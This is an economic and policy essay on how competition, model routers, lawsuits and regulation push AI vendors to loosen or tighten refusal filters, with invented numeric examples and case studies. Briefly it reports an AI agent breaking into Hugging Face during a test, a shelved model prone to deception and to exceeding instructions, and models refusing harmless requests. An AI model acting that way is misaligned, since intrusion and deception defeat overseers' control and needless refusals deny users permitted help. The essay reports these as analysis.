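| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
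| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and greater enmity make disaster more likely, although extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes more care the further it is ahead of the second team, so a close race is the most dangerous.

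All the teams would prefer to avoid this outcome. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives each team's average payoff, which simplifies to the expected safety level times 1 − e(n − 1)/n. With two teams, e = 1 and public capabilities, the average payoff is about 0.17. It would be 0.5 if both teams chose full safety, but a team that chose it alone could lose the race.

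Refusals fit this model only partly. When μ is high, a team gains little by cutting safety, much as a vendor whose AI model is far better than its rivals' gains little traffic by refusing less. But no vendor wins the market for AI answers permanently, and one that loses a category of requests this month can win it back later. In the race model, a disaster is also equally bad for every team, including the one that caused it. A vendor whose AI model helps a fraudster may lose nothing, so the temptation to cut protection could be stronger than in the race.

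*To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite assumption about who suffers. In its model, unsafe developers bear the risk they create, while safe developers pay an extra cost and progress more slowly. A company that bears its own risk should weigh the danger carefully, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also built up a private risk, which the researchers capped at 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups. The planned comparison found no clear difference between the groups. Participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind seemed to matter more. A company with lawyers and a risk department might respond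 to danger more than these participants did, but the result is a reason to doubt that managers would weigh risk as carefully as the models assume.

More recent theory contradicts Armstrong and colleagues on how information about rivals' capabilities affects racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Perpetual racing is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high, and the firms find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas firms that interact over time can slow down together if each can see the other doing so.

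Vendors competing over refusals can easily test how often a rival refuses harmless requests. It is harder to measure how often the rival complies with harmful ones, because judges disagree much more about those cases. If a rival starts refusing less, a vendor may be unable to tell whether the rival has improved its filter or lowered its protection. The vendor could then respond to a real improvement by weakening its own safeguards.

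*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing. A vendor could spend the savings on a more accurate classifier, or on a stronger model that needs a better classifier than it has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the result.

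### Competition between content platforms

Social media companies have competed over caution for longer than AI vendors have. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) models platforms that set rules about what people may post and users who each choose a platform or stay away. Users can read only a limited amount, so platforms compete for their attention. The paper discusses newcomers such as Gab, Parler, Bluesky and Mastodon, which tried to attract people who disliked Twitter's rules or whom Twitter had banned.

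This kind of competition can produce a "market for rules", in which people join the platforms whose rules they prefer. Some people prefer strict rules, so platforms can adopt different rules instead of all becoming more permissive. AI vendors have done this to some extent, with Venice selling an uncensored chatbot and Anthropic promoting its models as cautious.

A platform's source of revenue matters too. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) models a platform that can earn money from advertising or subscriptions. If users care much more about reading than posting, the ability to moderate makes the platform more likely to choose subscriptions. If users value posting highly enough, the platform doesn't moderate under either revenue model.

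These models of social media platforms probably make competition over AI refusals look safer than it is. An abusive post annoys other users, so a platform that removes it can keep more customers. An AI model gives a harmful answer privately to the person who asked for it, and the victims are usually not the vendor's customers in that transaction. The vendor may therefore lose customers only when it refuses. A company that puts a chatbot on its own website is closer to the social media case, because an abusive reply would reach its customers.

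### Mistakes that rivals expose

The case for competition is that a cautious vendor might not notice its own mistakes. Many refused customers reword the question or leave, and the vendor's records show only that a filter blocked something. If a rival answers the same kind of request for months without causing trouble, the vendor has evidence that its refusals were unnecessary.

Anthropic made this sort of comparison when it used other models to repeat the Amazon researchers' work on Fable 5. Hugging Face's success with GLM-5.2 was similarly informative.

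A vendor could learn some of this without rivals by reviewing a random sample of its refusals or reading appeals. But a monopolist has less reason to pay for that review, because customers with nowhere else to go will put up with more mistakes. Competition gives a vendor examples of better behaviour and more reason to look for them.

Needless refusals are easier to detect than harmful answers. An engineer can complain about a needless refusal within minutes, but someone whose savings go to a fraudster may never learn that an AI model wrote the email. A rival's permissive setting can therefore look harmless for a long time because nobody has connected the harm to its answers. As a result, vendors will tend to correct over-refusal faster than harmful compliance, even if they are trying to reduce both.

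### When loosening helps and when it harms

In an invented example, a vendor receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are harmless. It can choose between two settings of the same filter:

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 of 10 | 50 of 990 |
| Loose | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 |

Switching to the loose setting produces 45 more harmless answers and 4 more harmful ones. If each harmless answer gives society 1 unit of benefit and each harmful answer does H units of harm, society's net gain from loosening is 45 − 4H, which is positive whenever H is below 11.25.

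The vendor instead weighs the business it would keep against its own share of the harm. Let s be the chance that a refusal loses the business, with each piece of business worth 1 to the vendor. Loosening the filter prevents 49 refusals, so the vendor gains 49s. The 49 include refusals of harmful requests, because those customers pay too. Let k be the share of the harm that the vendor bears, through lawsuits, fines or lost reputation. The extra harmful answers cost the vendor 4Hk, so it loosens the filter if 49s > 4Hk.

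Routers and fallback lists raise s. The studies of chat users suggest that s is often low when a person has to switch by hand, although the studies didn't measure lost customers directly. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the vendor's gain from loosening rises from 9.8 to 39.2.

Here are two kinds of request with different values of H and k:

| | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to society of each harmful answer (H) | 5 | 100 |
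| Share that the vendor bears (k) | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Vendor's cost of loosening (4Hk) | 30 | 20 |
| Vendor's net gain when s = 0.2 | −20.2 | −10.2 |
| Vendor's net gain when s = 0.8 | +9.2 | +19.2 |
| Society's net gain from loosening | +25 | −355 |

The moderate case might be a crude joke that offends a few people but gets into the newspapers. The publicity harms the vendor more than the joke harms anyone else, so k is above 1. The vendor refuses too much when competition is weak. Strong competition makes it loosen the filter, and society gains 25.

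The severe case might be helping someone break into a company's network, where investigators rarely trace the damage back to the AI model. The vendor bears only a twentieth of the harm. It has the same reason to loosen when s rises, but this time society loses 355. In the vendor's own accounts, the second decision would look better than the first, with a profit of 19.2 instead of 9.2.

Competition doesn't always change the vendor's choice. If severe harm came with k = 1.5, loosening would cost the vendor 600, and it would keep the strict setting at any s. If moderate harm came with k = 0.05, loosening would cost it only 1, so it would choose the loose setting even with weak competition. Routers matter most between these extremes, when a vendor is cautious only because it has lost little business by refusing so far.

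In this example, the vendor's choice matches society's for every value of H if the share of harm it bears, k, is about 1.09 times s, or 0.22 when s is 0.2 and 0.87 when s is 0.8. Liability that was adequate when customers rarely switched could therefore become too low once routers make switching automatic. Lawsuits and regulation can raise k to compensate.

Competition can both correct a vendor's excess caution and weaken its protection, because H and k vary by subject. It could make the vendor's model more willing to write political satire, which would be a correction, and less careful about cyberattacks, which could seriously weaken protection.

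### Better filters

In the example so far, the vendor can only choose between two settings of one filter. A better filter might refuse 9 of the 10 harmful requests but only 5 of the harmless ones. Society would gain the 45 harmless answers without any extra harmful ones, whatever the value of H.

The vendor would gain 45s from this filter, or 36 when s is 0.8, minus the cost of developing it. Whether it invests depends on how much it could earn by loosening the old filter instead. In the severe case, loosening earns it 19.2, so it would pay up to 16.8 per 1,000 requests for the better filter. In the moderate case, it would pay up to 26.8. With weak competition, it would pay at most 9 in either case. Strong competition therefore increases both what the vendor would spend on a better filter and its incentive to loosen the old one.

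Raising k, the share of severe harm the vendor bears, makes the vendor more likely to improve its filter instead of loosening it. If k were 10% instead of 5%, loosening would cost the vendor 40 and earn it only 39.2. The vendor would then pay up to 36 for a better filter, more than twice as much as before.

Large vendors can spread the cost of developing a filter over more traffic. A filter that costs $10 million to develop adds $1 per 1,000 requests for a vendor with 10 billion requests, but $100 per 1,000 for one with 100 million. The smaller vendor is therefore more likely to loosen its filter or leave it out.

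The worse response is also faster to carry out. A vendor can change a threshold in an afternoon, while a better classifier may take months to train and test. If customers are leaving now, a vendor might loosen the old filter first and plan to replace it later. Anthropic did the reverse with Fable 5, starting with a broad filter. That order protects the public while the work is unfinished, but it works for a vendor only if its customers will wait.

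### When a rival would answer anyway

So far the example also assumes that a refusal stops the harm and that a refused customer gets nothing. A router undermines both assumptions. Suppose there are two equally capable vendors, everyone whose request one vendor refuses tries the other, and the vendors make their mistakes independently. The combined results are:

| | Harmful requests answered, of 10 | Harmless requests refused by both, of 990 |
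|---|---|---|
| Both vendors strict | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| One strict, one loose | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Both vendors loose | 7.5 | 0.03 |

When both vendors are strict, the fallback already gets an answer for nearly everyone with a harmless request. If one vendor then loosens its filter, the public gets about 2.3 more harmless answers and 3.6 more harmful ones. In the moderate case, with H = 5, the earlier gain of 25 becomes a loss of about 16. Routers can therefore remove most of the public benefit of loosening a filter in the same situation where they give vendors the strongest reason to loosen it.

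This result depends on the vendors making different mistakes. Hugging Face tried more than one commercial model and was refused each time, which suggests that the vendors' mistakes overlap. If two vendors refused exactly the same requests, falling back from one to the other would help no one, and loosening one filter would again produce a social gain of 25 in the moderate case. Competition is therefore most useful for correcting mistakes that the whole industry shares.

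A persistent attacker can also try more than two models. If ten strict vendors each refused 90% of harmful requests independently, an attacker who tried all ten would still get an answer 65% of the time. Strict filters at a few vendors offer little protection against this attacker unless those vendors' models can do something other models can't.

The table also shows how a series of reasonable decisions can lead to a bad result. The first vendor to loosen adds 3.6 harmful answers, but the second adds only 2.0. The second can truthfully say that its change does less damage because the first already answers many of these requests. If a third vendor answered everything, the first two could say that their refusals no longer prevented any harm. Each vendor might be right about its own effect, but the public would be far safer if all had stayed strict.

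### Safety policies that respond to rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, includes a limited version of this reasoning. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. It may also lower the safeguards it requires if another leading developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards.

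OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then adjust its safeguards in that area only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions rule out secretly matching a careless rival, and two companies that both followed the last condition could not keep undercutting each other. However, that condition ties the minimum to the rival's level, so if a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy it with very weak ones. The main limit would then be the first condition, and OpenAI itself decides whether an increase in risk is meaningful. That judgment is hardest in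 the situation described above, where each company's contribution looks small because others have already loosened their filters.

The clause doesn't treat losing customers as grounds for an adjustment. It also doesn't cover most refusals, such as those involving erotica, insulting jokes or ordinary fraud. It could matter for cybersecurity if a rival released an open-weight model with dangerous hacking abilities.

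The clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 version and said that Astra was the company's first model to reach the highest risk level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI was adding safeguards at the time, despite the competition. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, while its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These measures were meant to control models during development, so they don't show what OpenAI would do about refusals, but they slowed the company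 down in a close race.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. That commitment didn't depend on what rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

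Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic kept some protection that doesn't depend on what its rivals do. It promises that its classifiers for blocking help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as its first ones. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the February rewrite didn't lower any existing safeguard, though GovAI's initial reaction was rather negative.

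Anthropic's promise about its classifiers is a good way to handle competition over refusals in biology. It lets Anthropic reduce over-refusal by making the classifiers more accurate or exempting trusted users, but not by making the classifiers easier to get around. If Anthropic keeps the promise, commercial pressure should improve the classifiers without loosening them.

Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its rivals. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

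| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All rivals with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

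All three commitments can only raise Anthropic's protection. But neither commitment to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

The invented example gives some support to Anthropic's argument about acting alone. Suppose a strict vendor and a loose one each have half the market, and people don't try a second model after a refusal. Together they answer 3 harmful requests per 1,000. If the strict vendor's caution cuts its share to 20%, the total rises to 4.2. It would be 5 if both vendors were loose, so the strict vendor still prevents some harm, but less than half as much as before. The calculation leaves out Anthropic's other worry, that a developer that falls behind would be less able to do safety research. Still,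 the example gives a vendor that is losing customers a reason to keep its strict filter, at least for severe harms, and to spend what it can on making the filter more accurate.

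## What makes caution pay and permissiveness cost?

A vendor that loosens its filters may face lawsuits, fines or a ban, which can cost far more than the extra requests bring in. But these risks push vendors to refuse more on only a few subjects, mainly self-harm and sexual images. Business customers, public opinion and vendors' own decisions seem to reward safety in general, but there is little sign that they reward refusals.

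### Lawsuits over harmful answers

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages delusions, and promotes or fails to discourage violence and suicide, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into the product. OpenAI had released a version for teenagers in August. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the incidents in the suits may predate that version, but the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

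The states' main charge is that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was. A company could answer that charge by refusing more requests or by making weaker promises about safety. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders requiring changes to how ChatGPT operates, as well as penalties and damages.

One private suit is directly about refusals. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI removed a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. The table combines Ostrovsky's (2025) account in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* with the timeline in *News Alert* (2025), a summary by the family's side.

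| Date of guidelines | What OpenAI told the model to do about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example by saying that it can't answer |
| May 2024 | Stay in the conversation, but don't encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 2025 | Take care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm |

The family's side says that the last change downgraded the ban on encouraging self-harm. Ostrovsky notes that the ban still stood elsewhere in the same document, although self-harm was missing from a new list of disallowed content. The boy's daily chats rose from a few dozen in January to about 300 in April, which the summary presents as a result of the February change. The rise is weak evidence of the change's effect, since he may have been using ChatGPT more because his distress was growing.

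The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, blames competition. He told Ostrovsky that OpenAI relaxed the safeguards to increase engagement and compressed months of testing into a week to beat Google's Gemini. This is the most direct accusation so far that a vendor weakened a refusal rule under commercial pressure. OpenAI didn't respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment. If the case goes to trial, OpenAI's internal records could show whether its managers had rivals in mind when they changed the rule.

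However, a return to flat refusals might not be the safest outcome. Someone in crisis may need a reply that keeps them talking and directs them to help, and the 2024 rule could have been a reasonable attempt to provide one. The family objects most to the replies ChatGPT allegedly gave while it continued the conversation. A court could hold OpenAI liable for those replies without deciding that the company should have kept the old rule.

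The legal costs could be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on its social networks. To take invented numbers, suppose that a vendor handles 100 billion conversations a year and earns 1 cent from each, and that 0.1% of them concern self-harm. Those 100 million conversations bring in $1 million. If the vendor expects them to cost $500 million a year in lawsuits, it would rather lose them all to a rival than keep its current filter, so competition from routers would hardly matter.

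Liability will tend to increase over-refusal along with real protection, because lawyers can sue over a harmful answer far more easily than over a needless refusal. A vendor worried about lawsuits might, for example, refuse a nurse's question about suicide prevention. Liability also doesn't affect the other 99.9% of conversations, so the same vendor could become very strict about self-harm while loosening its filters on hacking.

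It is unclear how much vendors will have to pay. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. California has grouped many of the private suits into one proceeding in San Francisco.

It is less clear that vendors will be held liable when a user harms someone else. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, filed in June, alleges that before a student killed two people at Florida State University, ChatGPT answered his questions about guns and about when a campus building was busiest. A victim's widow has also sued. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the student planned and had no duty to warn. If courts accept this, vendors will continue to pay little for harm to third parties, and that is the kind of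 harm where competition is most likely to weaken protection.

In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states also criticised OpenAI for running an agent without the safety classifiers it uses in its products. The agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the complaint gives OpenAI a reason to filter its own experiments but doesn't affect how strictly OpenAI should filter customers' requests.

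### Grok's images and legal minimums

xAI had sold Grok as a chatbot that would do what others refused. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, the social network, asked it to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

X first blamed its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January, and the European Commission opened one too. That month X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

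Official pressure therefore seems to have led xAI to refuse more within weeks, although public anger was also intense at the time. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still appearing. In July, Jess Asato, a British MP, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

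Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but the deterrent also depends on how likely a fine is. If a company sees a 20% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is 2% of a year's revenue, so a permissive feature that adds more profit than that would still be profitable. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or should enforce the ones it has, and the slow progress of these cases supports enforcing existing rules.

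The EU has nevertheless added a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people. It took effect in the first week of December 2026. Unlike a lawsuit against one company, a ban applies to every vendor in the market, so a vendor that refuses the banned requests loses no business to lawful rivals. A narrow ban like this one should also cause little over-refusal, because few people have a legitimate reason to undress a stranger in a photograph.

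California sets a looser minimum for content about suicide and self-harm. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing such content. People harmed by a violation can sue. But the law doesn't set an error rate, so an operator could make its filter much looser and still have a protocol. The law also covers only companion chatbots, which leaves out most of the coding and office work that developers send through routers.

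These minimums are uneven, and a vendor can be strict in one subject and lax in another. Grok 4.20, for example, had the best combination of error rates in Weidener and colleagues' biology test a few months after the image scandal. Governments can also punish a vendor for a gap in a filter when no such minimum exists, as the US did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI has said it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Meta similarly urged its competitors to adopt the child-safety measures in its settlement. Both companies have an interest in sharing the burden, but common rules also make sense for the public, because a requirement on one vendor sends some of its users to others.

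### Do business customers pay for safeguards?

A company can have strict filters and still attract business customers. In Ramp's July spending data, more US businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI, although Claude Opus 4.7 had refused most of the harmless requests in the biology test two months earlier.

Most businesses probably never encountered those refusals. If biology made up 0.5% of a company's requests, Opus 4.7's 76.6% refusal rate would affect about 0.4% of the total. The company might accept that in return for better programming help. Anthropic's growth is therefore good evidence that customers tolerate filters outside their own field, but it doesn't show that customers want those filters.

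Fable 5's poor sales are a slightly better test, because businesses could choose Anthropic's less restricted Opus models instead. But Fable 5 also cost more, so even this comparison within one vendor doesn't separate the effect of filters from the effect of price.

Cloud providers could measure demand for safeguards separately from demand for the model itself. Some sell models with optional content filters, which the Oversight Board switched off for its test of political speech. The model is the same with or without the filter, so the share of companies that leave it on would be a much better measure of demand for safeguards. The providers would have to exclude customers who had never looked at the setting, since many people keep the default.

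What buyers want probably depends on who will use the model. A bank may want strict filters on a chatbot that talks to the public, because a customer could post an offensive reply online. The same bank's security team would want a model that reads malware without refusing. Both are paying for a model they can rely on, and for the security team a refusal is a failure. Demand for safe products can therefore push a vendor towards fewer refusals as well as more.

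### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest recent case of a vendor losing a large customer by saying no. The dispute was over what a customer may do with Claude under its contract, not over a model refusing a particular request.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March, his department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

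OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department soon after the deadline passed, and the race argument predicts that a rival would step in this quickly. The department also went beyond changing suppliers by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that her ruling still left the Pentagon free to drop Claude because of Anthropic's restrictions. In September, a court in Washington ruled 2–1 in a separate case that the department could lawfully exclude Claude from its systems, including where contractors had built it in.

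Consumers reacted in Anthropic's favour. Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US store within days of the refusal. But the app is free to download, and some people may have been curious about a product in the news. The July business figures, which came more than four months later, show no collapse in demand, but they can't show how many customers Anthropic gained or lost over the dispute.

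Anthropic also earned the reward for a particular kind of refusal, publicly turning down a powerful customer over surveillance and weapons, which many people oppose. When Fable 5 refused to explain what a cell is, people ridiculed the company. Public support could help a vendor keep a few well-known limits, but it does almost nothing to protect the ordinary filter that blocks a fraudster, because nobody outside the conversation hears about the refusal.

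### OpenAI's shelved model

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be much better at working without human help.

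This is good evidence that a leading vendor will sometimes put safety ahead of a release, but weak evidence about refusals. OpenAI rejected the model for doing things nobody had authorised, which business customers would dislike too. A model can refuse very few requests and still stay within its permissions, so OpenAI could stay strict about deception while competing hard to refuse less.

Other pressures probably contributed. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and states were already questioning the company about it. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it still had a leading model. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Outsiders can't rely on a voluntary choice, because the same managers could decide differently when a rival is ahead.

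### Vendors that are harder to reach

Regulators and plaintiffs need a company to act against. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general sent a warning about chatbots and children to 12 companies, including small firms such as Chai AI and Nomi AI as well as Google and Meta (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). Kentucky has since sued Character.AI, a smaller chatbot company (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). Being small therefore does not protect a company with a well-known app.

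Companies that host open-weight models are harder to pursue. A popular model can have ten or more hosts, so if a state stopped one, customers could move to another, perhaps abroad. People who run the model on their own computers don't need a host. The developer may be in China, and it can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

How many refused requests move to another model depends on how users reach the first one. Suppose a large vendor receives 1,000 harmful requests and, after a lawsuit, refuses 900 of them instead of 500. If users take 30% of the 400 newly refused requests to an open-weight model that answers them, 120 are still answered and the lawsuit has prevented 280 harmful answers. If all 400 go through a router that automatically switches to such a model, the lawsuit has prevented none, and the vendor has lost 400 requests.

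The teenagers in the OpenAI lawsuits were using ChatGPT directly, and a distressed 15-year-old is unlikely to have a list of fallback models. Liability could protect such users well even if open-weight models stay unfiltered. It will do much less to stop a criminal who is willing to set up a router or rent a server.

Governments could try to close part of this gap by regulating routers. OpenRouter is an identifiable company that decides where many refused requests go next, so a law could require it not to pass on requests that a vendor has blocked for certain severe harms. OpenRouter would need better labels to do this fairly, because a vendor's "cyber" label doesn't distinguish an attacker from an engineer reading a log. Customers could also avoid the rule by running open-source gateway software such as LiteLLM on their own servers.
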